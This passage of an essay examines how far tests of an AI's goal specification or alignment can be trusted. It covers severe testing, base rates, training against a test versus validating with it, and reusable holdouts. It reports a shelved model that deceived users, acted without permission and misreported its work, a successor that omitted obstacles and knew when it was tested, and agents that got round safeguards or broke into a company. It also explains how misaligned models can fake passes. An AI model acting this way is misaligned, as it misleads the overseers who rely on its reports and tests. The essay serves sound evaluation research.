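A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* pointed out that there is no problem to solve if people can see and understand the plan before the AI executes it. Anyone can read a plan to boil a kettle, so it hardly matters whether the planner knew about q. But a plan for copying a strawberry cell by cell may be impossible for anyone to check line by line. The designers then have to rely on indirect evidence, and it helps to know that the plan met requirements it was not built to meet.

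The analogy with curve fitting is imperfect because Douglas and Magnus restrict Hitchcock and Sober's argument to inferring a pattern from noisy measurements, and a goal specification contains no measurement noise. Even in machine learning, fitting noise closely isn't always harmful. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the puzzle of models that fit noisy training data exactly but still do well on new data. The argument for holding q back still applies without noise, since it assumes only that a plan from a wrong g is less likely to meet q than a plan from a right one, and that this difference shrinks or disappears when the planner aims at q.

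Dellsén points out that accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to existing data, also has an advantage. Scientists who have already committed to a hypothesis have a motive to doctor the data that will test it, while scientists who fit a hypothesis to existing data had no such motive when they collected them. Accommodated data are therefore somewhat more likely to be genuine, other things being equal. Holding q back creates a similar temptation because it makes a pass worth faking. But the advantage of accommodation disappears if the designers know that the test is unrigged, because Dellsén's argument applies only when there is some doubt that the data are genuine.

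### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives two conditions in *Severe Testing* (2025) for data to count as evidence for a hypothesis H. H must agree with the data, and H would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is severe. For a specification test with a pass-or-fail result, severity amounts to high detection power.

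Mayo's account explains why it matters whether the planner designed its plan to pass the check, and also why it sometimes doesn't. In one of her examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone computes the average of a class's exam scores and then hypothesizes that the class average is that number. The hypothesis comes from the scores, but it could not fit them if it were false, so it has passed a severe test. Similarly, if q listed everything the designers wanted, they could safely show it to the planner, because no unacceptable plan would satisfy it. Real lists have gaps, and a planner that aims to satisfy the list can do so while exploiting a gap.

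A severe test of H must also guard against every way H could be false. In Mayo's example, someone sees one white swan and compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. The white swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is infinite. But the first has hardly been tested, because the swan is also compatible with 30% or 60% of swans being white. A specification test can mislead in the same way. If the spending limit would certainly catch the café loophole, a pass rules that loophole out, but g might still allow the puddle. By Mayo's standard, g has not passed a severe test for puddles, even if the average detection power is 80%.

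Mayo doesn't accept that a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses measures the strength of evidence. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) states the view she opposes, that data support one hypothesis over another whenever the data are more probable under the first. She objects that the ratio need not reflect how people selected the data or the hypotheses. The calculation at the start of this section avoids her swan problem if "wrong" covers every possible fault, but it avoids the selection problem only if the probability of a pass is calculated for the whole procedure, including any versions of g that the designers tried and discarded.

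The main objection to severe testing is that it neglects base rates, meaning how common something is before anyone tests for it. Dethier (2025), in *Who’s Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, works through a medical version. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test gives the wrong result 5% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the probability that they have the disease is

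0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%.

Howson argued that a theory of evidence is unsound if it treats a positive test as a good reason to believe that a person is ill when only one person in 1,000 has the disease and 5% of healthy people test positive. Likewise, if only one specification in 1,000 were right and 5% of the wrong ones passed, nearly all of those that passed would be wrong.

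One of Mayo's replies is that the kind of test she defends is meant for cases where no base rate is available, and that a statistician who has one should use it. Dethier thinks this answers the charge of unsoundness. Mayo also replies that scientists want to know how well a test has probed a hypothesis, as well as how probable the hypothesis is. Dethier finds some support for this in the theory of knowledge. Someone with one of 10,000 lottery tickets can be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers would deny that the holder knows this before the draw, because the holder would believe the same thing if the ticket were going to win.

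Mayo's third reply, in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), concerns a student named Isaac who gets very high scores on a test of readiness for college. Only 5% of students who aren't ready score so well, but Isaac comes from a town where one student in 1,000 is ready. Critics who use that figure as the starting probability will conclude that Isaac is probably not ready, and would have concluded the same whatever he scored. They would count a student with identical scores from a better-prepared town as ready. Mayo thinks it is a mistake to treat the share of ready students in a town as the probability that one particular student is ready. Dethier doubts that this will persuade anyone committed to Bayesian methods.

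Base rates matter for the decision to let an agent act, because the expected harm depends on the probability that g is wrong. But nobody has an agreed base rate for sound goal specifications, and it isn't obvious whether to count those for coffee agents, those by the same team, or all those that anyone has written. Designers can therefore report the detection power and false alarm rate separately from their own prior. Two people who agree about the test can still disagree about whether to run the agent. With a likelihood ratio of 95, someone who starts out 30% confident that g is right should end up at 98%, while someone who starts at one in 1,000 should end up at only 9%.

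### An agent that fails at random

A loophole is a lasting property of g, but an agent can also have a fault that shows up only on some runs. Suppose a coffee agent spills the cup with probability r on each run, independently of the others. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^n.

If some value of r would make n clean runs less than 5% probable, those runs are good evidence against that value. The highest failure rate that they don't exclude is the one for which the probability is exactly 5%:

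(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Passes in a row, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, a single pass excludes only failure rates above 95%. An agent that spills nine cups out of ten still has a 10% chance of a clean first run, which is above the 5% cutoff, so one pass doesn't rule that agent out. After n independent passes with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

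The 95% means that, whatever the agent's true failure rate r is, this method will produce a bound below it at most 5% of the time. Giving a probability for r itself requires a prior. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, one pass would lower the expected rate from one half to one third, and the rate would have a 95% probability of being below 78%. That bound is a little better than the one in the first row of the table, but most people would still not accept it for a machine that carries hot coffee.

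The formula can also use an estimate of detection power. Suppose the designers write 10 specifications that they know to be faulty, and all 10 fail the test. If these are a random sample of the faults that matter, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty specifications that pass is 26%. If the designers use that bound in place of 1%, a pass raises their confidence from 30% to about 61%, instead of to 98%. To bring the bound down to 1%, they would need about 300 faulty specifications to all fail the test.

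Repeating a test helps only if the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If the optimiser always returns the same plan for the same g and world model, 100 runs of the specification test will give the same result and count as only one observation. If the agent spills only on wet floors, 100 runs without a spill on a dry floor don't test for that fault.

### Fails and false alarms

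A fail multiplies the odds that g is right by a different ratio, P(fail | g is right) / P(fail | g is wrong). In the middle case from the start of the section, a right g fails 5% of the time and a wrong one 60%, so a fail divides the odds by 12, whereas a pass multiplies them by only 2.4. A fail therefore lowers the designers' confidence from 30% to about 3%. If Gillen's condition on q holds and the world model is accurate, a right g never fails, so the ratio is zero and a single fail could refute g.

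Random failures produce a similar imbalance when the designers can tolerate very few of them. If one agent fails once in 1,000 runs and another fails once in 10, a pass is only 1.11 times more probable from the first agent, but a fail is 100 times more probable from the second.

A fail is weaker evidence when false alarms are common. False alarms can come from requirements that nobody cares about, such as the one about the kettle, from errors in the world model, and from careless wording. For example, Gillen's requirement about the number of people in the house covers changes the plan didn't cause, unlike the one about future visitors. A sound coffee plan would therefore fail if the world model predicted that a lodger would come home during the 5 minutes.

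Suppose the designers add several strict requirements of this kind, so that a wrong g fails 80% of the time and a right one fails 50% of the time. A pass now multiplies the odds that g is right by 2.5, slightly more than before. But a fail lowers the designers' confidence from 30% to only 21%, compared with 3% before. Extra requirements can therefore make a fail much less informative while barely changing how informative a pass is.

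False alarms also make up a larger share of fails when most specifications are right. Suppose a team's specifications are right 99% of the time, and it uses the original test, which fails 5% of right specifications and 60% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 specifications, 495 right ones and 60 wrong ones fail, so about 89% of the fails are false alarms. A fail still raises the probability that g is wrong from 1% to 11%, which may be reason enough to shut down an agent that is easy to restart.

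People can then check which requirement the plan broke and by how much. For example, one extra person in the house might be the lodger, but forty extra people are probably couriers. In Gillen's outline, the world model returns only "true" or "false" for the whole of q, so the designers would have to record the result for each requirement separately.

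## When the test selects what can pass it

Designers whose specification fails will usually try a new g or rework the old one, and they stop once something passes. If they persist long enough, something nearly always will. What the final pass shows therefore depends on what they did after each failure.

### Discarding failures or training on them

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott compared two ways of using an imperfect test. In his example, a developer has a long list of ideas for training an AI, and 90% of them would produce a misaligned one. 90% of aligned AIs pass the test and 90% of misaligned AIs fail it. But training adjusts an AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a small adjustment is enough to make any misaligned AI that fails the test pass it while leaving it misaligned.

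One strategy is to test the AI only after training is over. If it fails, the developer throws it away and trains another from a different random idea. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass. The developer will therefore need between five and six attempts on average to get an AI that passes, and that AI has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The other strategy is to train against the test by adding a penalty to the loss when the AI fails. Training then pushes any AI that would have failed towards the nearest one that passes, which is probably also misaligned. Nearly every AI passes, and the chance that the result is aligned stays near 10%. MacDermott presents this as likely but not proven, because nobody can be sure what path training will take once the loss has changed.

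Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French, and their test is whether the person can translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stands on a street corner and asks people. The first person who can translate it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster that announces the prize and the phrase, so the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT and collects the money. Alice and Bob used the same test, but Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

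MacDermott concludes that developers should use such tests for validation and not for training. The assumed numbers may be too favorable, though. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned, and MacDermott accepts that the outlook would then be bleak. Several decent tests could help if they were independent. With the original numbers, passing two independent tests would raise the chance from 10% to 90%, but two tests that miss the same misaligned AIs would leave it at 50%.

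MacDermott also concedes that real validation isn't a random draw. Engineers look at how their earlier ideas scored before choosing the next one, and they usually want the highest score, not just a pass. MacDermott still thinks this is much closer to Alice's method than to Bob's, because overfitting to a validation set is a far smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

### A better AI with weaker evidence

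A detailed reply to MacDermott argues that the two uses differ only in degree. Training data may already contain material resembling the test, such as internet text in which an AI says it is aligned, so a developer who adds no penalty may still be training on the test to some extent. The reply also points out that the training method affects both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

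Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the odds before the test. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake a pass and its values may still be easy to change, so training it to pass could improve those values. The same training might only teach a finished, capable model to fake a pass. A developer who can afford only one training run can't use a strategy that requires discarding five.

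Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned AIs from 10% to 60%, and that every AI then passes. The developer now has a 60% chance of an aligned AI, which is better than the 50% from discarding failures. But the pass is no evidence for that 60%, since a misaligned AI would have passed too, so the developer has to learn the figure from some other source. The reply is therefore a good objection to a rule against ever training on a test. It doesn't show that the pass is evidence of alignment, and it includes the point that anyone who only wants to measure alignment should keep the test out of training.

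Some tests are worse than useless because misaligned AIs pass them more often than aligned ones do. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for confessing very few mistakes. A mostly aligned AI that makes small mistakes and admits them will struggle to pass, while a dishonest one can stay silent. Discarding the AIs that fail then leaves the developer worse off than keeping the first AI.

### What earlier failures reveal

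MacDermott gets 50% by assuming that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. One commenter expected the chances to be correlated, because many ideas will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. The reply gives two more reasons for correlation: the same few people come up with the ideas and discuss them with each other, and successive training runs may differ only in a few settings.

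Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the easy world 50% of candidates are sound, and in the hard world only 1% are. The test is right 90% of the time for sound and faulty candidates alike. A candidate that passes is then 90% likely to be sound in the easy world but only about 8% likely in the hard one, so the designers need to know which world they are in. Failures are evidence for the hard world, because 89% of candidates fail there, compared with 50% in the easy world.

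| Failures before the first pass | Probability of the easy world | Probability that the passing candidate is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 75% |
| 1 | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |

A candidate is about 75% likely to be sound if the pass comes on the first attempt, but only about 25% likely if it comes after five failures. This drop occurs even if nobody tampers with anything or learns from the failures, because five failures in a row have a 56% chance in the hard world and a 3% chance in the easy one.

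Someone outside the team may hear only that a candidate passed. If the team would have kept going until one did, a pass was coming in both worlds, so hearing about it doesn't help the outsider tell them apart. The outsider's figure should be halfway between 90% and 8%, or about 49%. An outsider who assumes the pass came on the first attempt will say 75%.

### Using the same held-out test again

Things change again when each failure informs the next attempt. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers were decided by coin tosses, so nobody can expect to score above 50% on new questions of the same kind. A contestant who can't see the questions submits a random set of answers and learns only the total score. If the score is below 50, the contestant reverses every answer in the set. After 100 rounds, the contestant takes the majority answer to each question across the 100 sets.

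Each round's answers are right about 54% of the time after any reversal, while the majority answers are right about 79% of the time. The contestant has learned only the quirks of this one test and would be back at 50% on a new one.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 how to slow this down with a reusable holdout. Analysts may explore a training set freely but never see the held-out data. When they ask how well an idea works, a procedure compares its results on the two sets. If the results are close, the procedure reports the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ more, the idea has overfitted, and the procedure reports the held-out result with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before analysts need new data, so they can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting.

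Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a related guarantee for an AI that earns a reward whenever its predictions improve. The reward comes from a sealed audit, a fixed body of test data that the AI can't choose, alter or inspect. If E is a model's average error on the audit, then

reward for one step = E(model before the step) − E(model after it).

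A step that makes the model worse earns a negative reward. When the rewards are added up, the terms for the models in between cancel, leaving a total of E(first model) − E(last model), so the AI earns nothing overall by changing the model and then changing it back.

This is exact only if E is the true error over everything the audit is meant to represent. A real audit has a limited number of examples, n, and some models will do better on them than they deserve. Let Δ be the largest difference between measured and true error for any model the AI could reach. Then

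measured improvement ≤ true improvement + 2Δ,

with one Δ for the first model and one for the last. The number of steps in between doesn't matter. If the AI could reach N different models, and errors lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of examples

Δ ≤ R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

For example, with 1,000 examples, 1,000 possible models, errors between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, measured improvement can exceed true improvement by at most about 0.15. With a million possible models, the limit is still only about 0.19. However, N counts every model the AI could have reached, including those it never tried. A large neural network can often reach a model that has memorised the whole audit, and Δ is then too large for the guarantee to be useful.

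Mittal and Gupta tried breaking each condition in turn, on small grid puzzles where errors ran from 0 to about 4.6.

| What they changed | How the reward went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that made the model worse cost nothing | The AI could forget something and earn a reward for relearning it | Total reward exceeded the real change by 1.49 |
| The AI earned its reward on data it had picked itself | Progress on that data need not carry over to the audit | Apparent progress was about 40 times the progress on the audit |
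| The AI trained on the audit itself, which had 24 examples | It could memorise them | An apparent gain of 2.39 and a true loss of 1.50 |
| An attacker saw the exact audit score after every attempt | It could fit the audit's quirks, like the contestant with the coin tosses | Measured improvement exceeded true improvement by 3.24 |

In the last attack, the attacker had 8,000 attempts against 200 examples, and in all 20 runs the excess went above 1.64, the value Mittal and Gupta had calculated for 2Δ. Three defences reduced the excess to zero: rounding the scores, releasing only one score, and using a "ladder", which announces a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Scoring each attempt on a fresh random part of the audit reduced the excess to 1.37, which counts as a successful defence because it is below 1.64, though it is still a lot of false progress. A larger audit also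 worked. The attack always succeeded against 800 examples or fewer and never against 3,200 or more.

### Reworking g until it passes

Gillen warned that designers who rework g after each failure are training on the validation set. Hiding q from the planner doesn't prevent this, because the designers can see q and write g. Suppose the coffee plan with couriers from every café fails on spending. The designers add "spend no money" to g and run the test again. This time the planner takes a housemate's fresh cup, which may satisfy all nine requirements. One of q's requirements has reached the planner through g, even though the planner still can't see q.

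The 1,000 specifications from the earlier example illustrate the effect when the noise and spending limits are the only test. Of these, 300 are right, 560 have a loophole that the test catches, and 140 have one that it misses. Ignoring false alarms, if the designers discard every specification that fails, 440 remain, and 68% of those are right.

Suppose the designers rework all 560 failures until they pass. If half of the repairs fix the specification and the other half only move the planner to a loophole that the test misses, all 1,000 specifications pass and 58% are right. If four repairs in five are real, the figure is 75%. Reworking the failures therefore beats discarding them only if more than 68% of the repairs are real, and the designers can't use the test to check this, because every specification now passes. An engineer who finds out why the planner wanted forty couriers is more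 likely to make a real repair than one who bans couriers, but both of their specifications pass.

The defences against reused audits suggest an approach here, but it has a drawback. With nine requirements in q, a single "true" or "false" has two possible values, while a separate result for each requirement gives 512 possible patterns. Separate results make false alarms easier to recognise, but they also show the designers which line to patch. One compromise is to reveal the details for part of q and give the rest to an independent group, like the one Feynman described for the shuttle software. The group runs its part once, after the final change to g. If g fails and the designers change it again, the group needs new requirements.

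New requirements are harder to find than new data. Mittal and Gupta can draw thousands more examples from the same source, and their formula requires those examples to be a random sample of it. The designers of the coffee agent thought of nine things to put in q, and no formula gives the number of other things they care about but left out. Even Mittal and Gupta's guarantee covers only improvement on the audit, which may also omit something that matters to users.

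### A shelved model and its successor

In a real case from September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

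Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the same base model and give it more reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to produce later GPT-6 models. 鲍's *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra* reported that Jain also said the company would investigate every stage of development, including whether its reinforcement learning was encouraging the right behaviour. That investigation could lead to a real repair, but adding more reward for passing the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would be like Bob's poster.

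GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings from its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. On most alignment tests, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model released in early September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it was being tested.

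If GPT-6.2 Astra came out of the plan to retrain the same base model, it is a reworked candidate rather than a fresh draw, so MacDermott's 50% calculation doesn't apply to it. Leaving out an obstacle is close to the misreporting that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, so the result about obstacles suggests that the underlying fault may have survived. But the result also suggests that the developer didn't simply train the model to pass every honesty test, because a model trained that way would probably have scored better on this one.

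By comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, users can see whether the new model is better than the one they had. To judge how much the later results show, an outsider would also need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, and the scores of both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on new tests of the same behaviour. If GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than GPT-6.1 Astra on the old tests but no better on the new ones, the extra training probably taught it only to pass the old tests.

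The outsider would also need to know how many versions OpenAI tried in between, and what it did with each result. This is harder to determine than the number of failed candidates in the two-worlds example. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A single released model can therefore result from many such small decisions, none of which would appear in a list of shelved models.

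OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses some of the relevant facts for an earlier model. It identifies two tests that OpenAI built after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra. The first measures how often a model tries to get round a second AI that has just blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol, a still earlier model, tried in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. The second measures how often a model looks for a way round a warning such as a denial of access. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Because the tests didn't exist during training, OpenAI can't have trained GPT-6 Astra on them, and the 19% shows that the second test could still find faults.

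The system card describes a third test more carefully. This test, which OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, tempts the model to attack part of the test's own machinery. GPT-6 Astra made no attacks. In an explanation added to the system card six days after publication, OpenAI says that it made no training tasks to target this test, but that its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Readers can judge from this explanation how far the test was from the training, which they couldn't do from the result alone.

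However, a test is new only the first time it is used. OpenAI reuses its fixed tests from one generation of models to the next, so a test that it built after training GPT-6 Astra was available before it finished GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can also use the same failure to design both tests and training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused access to a model after it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, they used what they had learned to write new tests and improve the model's alignment. That is a sensible response, but if the new tests closely resemble the new training, passing them is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

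Some outsiders may soon see more of this history. On 16 November, the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have access to training data, test results and records of interventions in training, and will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers. It will publish its findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce, another of the four, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the alignment tests. It would not learn how test results affect release decisions until a second assessment, which it and OpenAI hope to carry out in early 2027.

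## Formal results on whether a test can identify an agent's goals

Good behaviour in a test can have more than one explanation, which is one reason outside assessors ask for training records as well as scores. A few researchers have used proofs to study whether any test, however well designed, could identify an agent's goals. Some proved that a short test can do this, and others proved that no finite test can.

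### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a test of a few questions that a person could give to any robot and that only a robot with the right values would pass.

Their definition of alignment uses the idea of a policy, a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in every state of its environment. The human has a reward function R, which gives each state a number. The value of a policy from a state s is the total reward, by the human's numbers, that the policy can be expected to bring from s onwards. A reward that comes t steps later counts for γ^t of its size, where γ is a discount factor below 1. A policy π is ε-aligned if, from every state s,

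value of the best policy from s − value of π from s ≤ ε.

If ε = 0, the policy is exactly aligned. This definition depends only on what the robot does, so a robot that cares about nothing is exactly aligned if it always happens to do the best thing.

To infer goals from behaviour, Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it has its own reward function R′ and takes only actions that are optimal under R′. They then define two sets.

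- The *consistent reward set* of a policy contains every reward function under which that policy is one of the best.
- The *aligned reward set* of R contains every reward function R′ whose best policies are all best under R too.

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee to a desk across a floor with two rows of three cells. The top row has a dry start cell, a wet cell and the desk, in that order, and the bottom row has three dry cells. The robot can try to move in four directions, stays where it is if it hits a wall, and finishes when it reaches the desk. The human's reward is −1 for each step on a dry cell and −5 for each step on a wet one, because the robot might slip. Ignoring discounting for simplicity, and counting the start, the total reward is −6 for the shortcut through the wet cell and −4 for the dry detour, so the human wants the detour.

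Let d and w be the robot's own rewards for dry and wet cells. The robot is aligned if, in every cell, the human's preferred action earns more total reward than each alternative under d and w. At the start, the detour crosses four dry cells and the shortcut crosses one dry and one wet, so alignment requires 4d > d + w, or w < 3d. Bumping into a wall adds a dry step, so alignment also requires d < 0, because otherwise the robot could delay without losing reward. The five cells before the desk give 15 such comparisons, but the other 13 follow from these two.

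| Robot's rewards (dry, wet) | What the robot does | In the consistent set? | In the aligned set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −20 | Takes the detour | Yes | Yes |
| −1, −2 | Takes the wet shortcut | No | No |
| 1, −5 | Stays on the dry floor and never arrives | No | No |
| −1, −3 | Takes either route | Yes | No |
| 0, 0 | Anything at all | Yes | No |

Each comparison cuts the plane of possible rewards along a line and keeps one side, which mathematicians call a half-space. The aligned rewards lie where the half-spaces overlap. In general, the reward can be a weighted sum of any features of a state, and the condition is

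weights · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

for every state s, every best action a and every worse action b. Here Φ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the robot can expect to meet if it takes action a in s and then follows the human's best policy. The consistent set has the same conditions with ≥ in place of >, so it lets in the last two robots in the table. They have no reason to avoid the detour, but no reason to take it either.

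A single pass of Gillen's specification test resembles the weaker condition, because it covers only one of the plans that claim (b) is about.

### Four kinds of question

Brown and colleagues prove that a human can use any one of four kinds of question to verify the exact alignment of a rational robot that shares the human's features.

- The human can ask for the robot's weights, which takes one query.
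- The human can ask for the robot's reward in particular states. With k features, at most k answers are enough to solve for the weights, so the coffee robot needs two.
- The human can ask how much total reward the robot expects from particular states and actions. This takes at most k(m + 1) queries, where m is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. For the coffee robot, that is four.
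- The human can ask which of two routes the robot prefers. Two well-chosen questions are enough for the coffee robot: four dry cells or one dry and one wet, and four dry cells or five.

All four methods assume that the robot answers truthfully. A robot that wanted to pass could recite the human's weights. The theorem treats a query as a direct reading of the robot's values, which is much more than an interviewer gets.

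A pass also covers only one environment. The robot with rewards of −2 per dry cell and −20 per wet cell is aligned on the small floor. In another building, the detour might have eight dry cells and the shortcut still only one wet cell. Not counting the starting cell, the human's rewards would total −8 for the detour and −5 for the shortcut, so the human would prefer the shortcut. The robot would still take the detour, because its rewards would total −16 for the detour and −20 for the shortcut.

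### Two environments in place of infinitely many

The paper's second theorem deals with this problem by letting the tester design the environments. The tester builds just two and looks at the robot's complete policy in each. A pass then covers every environment with the same states and human reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ.

The method uses gambles, much as economists do to measure how much someone values something. The tester first rescales the human's rewards so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. In any other state, the robot can stay forever or take a gamble that moves it permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst with probability 1 − α. If the human values a state at 0.6, a robot with the same values is indifferent when α = 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.05, α is 0.55 in the first environment, where the robot should stay, and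 0.65 in the second, where it should gamble. A robot that makes the right choice in every state in both environments must have rescaled rewards within 0.05 of the human's.

The remaining step is from similar rewards to similar behaviour. If the robot's rewards are off by at most δ per step, its estimate of any policy's value is off by at most δ/(1 − γ). At worst it overrates its own policy by that much and underrates the best policy by the same amount, so the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). To guarantee a loss of at most ε, the tester sets

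δ = ε(1 − γ)/2.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this gives the tolerance of 0.05. The theorem allows discount factors to differ between environments, but when γ = 0.99 the same tolerance guarantees only that the robot loses at most 10. The largest possible total reward also grows, from 10 to 100, so the tolerance guarantees that the robot loses no more than 10% of the largest possible total.

Failing the test is less conclusive, because a robot that misjudges one state by slightly more than δ fails even though its loss may be only about half of ε.

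The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that values all states equally. That robot is indifferent between staying and gambling, so it could stay everywhere in the first environment, gamble everywhere in the second, and pass.

| Assumption | Four kinds of question | Two built environments |
|---|---|---|
| The robot perfectly maximises some reward function | Yes | Yes |
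| The human knows their own reward function exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features | Yes | No |
| What the tester can find out | The robot's true weights, rewards, values or preferences | The robot's complete policy in both environments |
| The tester's control over the environment | None, but the tester knows how it works | Complete |
| The robot prefers some states to others | No, because the test checks this | Yes, though only the proof reveals it |
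| The robot has the same reward function in the test and in use | Yes | Yes |

Brown and colleagues relaxed the second assumption in a driving simulation, where they built tests from choices between pairs of car journeys. When a program with a known reward function made the choices, the best tests were 100% accurate, one of which had only six questions. In a small pilot where people made the choices, the test was 72% accurate.

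### Why watching actions cannot prove alignment

A tester can often see only what a robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that, in this case, no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment, even in a finite environment.

The robot that values nothing shows why. It values every action equally, so any choice counts as rational, and it might choose at random. Suppose the tester places it once in each of the five cells before the desk. It has a one in four chance of making the right move in each cell, so it gets all five right once in 1,024 attempts on average. The chance of passing n such rounds is (1/1,024)^n, which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If the tester could read off the probability of each action in every cell, the problem would disappear, because the tester would immediately see that the robot was choosing at random.

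Certainty is a very high standard, however. A robot that always takes the human's best action is 1,024 times more likely than the random one to pass a single round. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing which states to watch a robot act in. The best one was right nearly every time in randomly generated grid worlds.

### Telling a goal from a mistake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent is rational. Its motivating case is a machine that learns what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to distinguish actions that reveal a goal from errors.

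In one formal model, an agent consists of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and includes any biases the agent has. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with any goal. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

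Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The following pairs all send the coffee robot on the same dry detour.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the detour whatever the rewards are | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action on the detour policy, 0 for any other |
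| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action on the detour policy, 0 for any other |
| Maximises total reward | −1 for dry cells, −5 for wet cells |
| Minimises total reward | 1 for dry cells, 5 for wet cells |

Describing the first three pairs takes little more than a copy of the policy, so they are close to the shortest explanation possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, at least for human behaviour, the explanation people would find reasonable is longer because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation has to record how strong this effect is and which goods it applies to.

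That conjecture is the weaker part of their argument. Human goals and biases may take a long time to describe, but human behaviour might have no shorter explanation. The last two rows of the table don't depend on the conjecture. They differ only by a change of sign in both the planner and the rewards, which hardly affects the length of a program. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

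People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which aren't learned from observation. An example would be that people usually try to get what they want rather than avoid it. This assumption is enough to rule out the last row.

For the specification test, this result matters mainly for claim (c). The designers wrote g and supplied the optimiser, so they don't need to infer either from behaviour. But if they want to know whether the agent as a whole pursues u, and can only watch it run the test and act on the answer, they face the same problem as someone watching the coffee robot.

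### Looking inside

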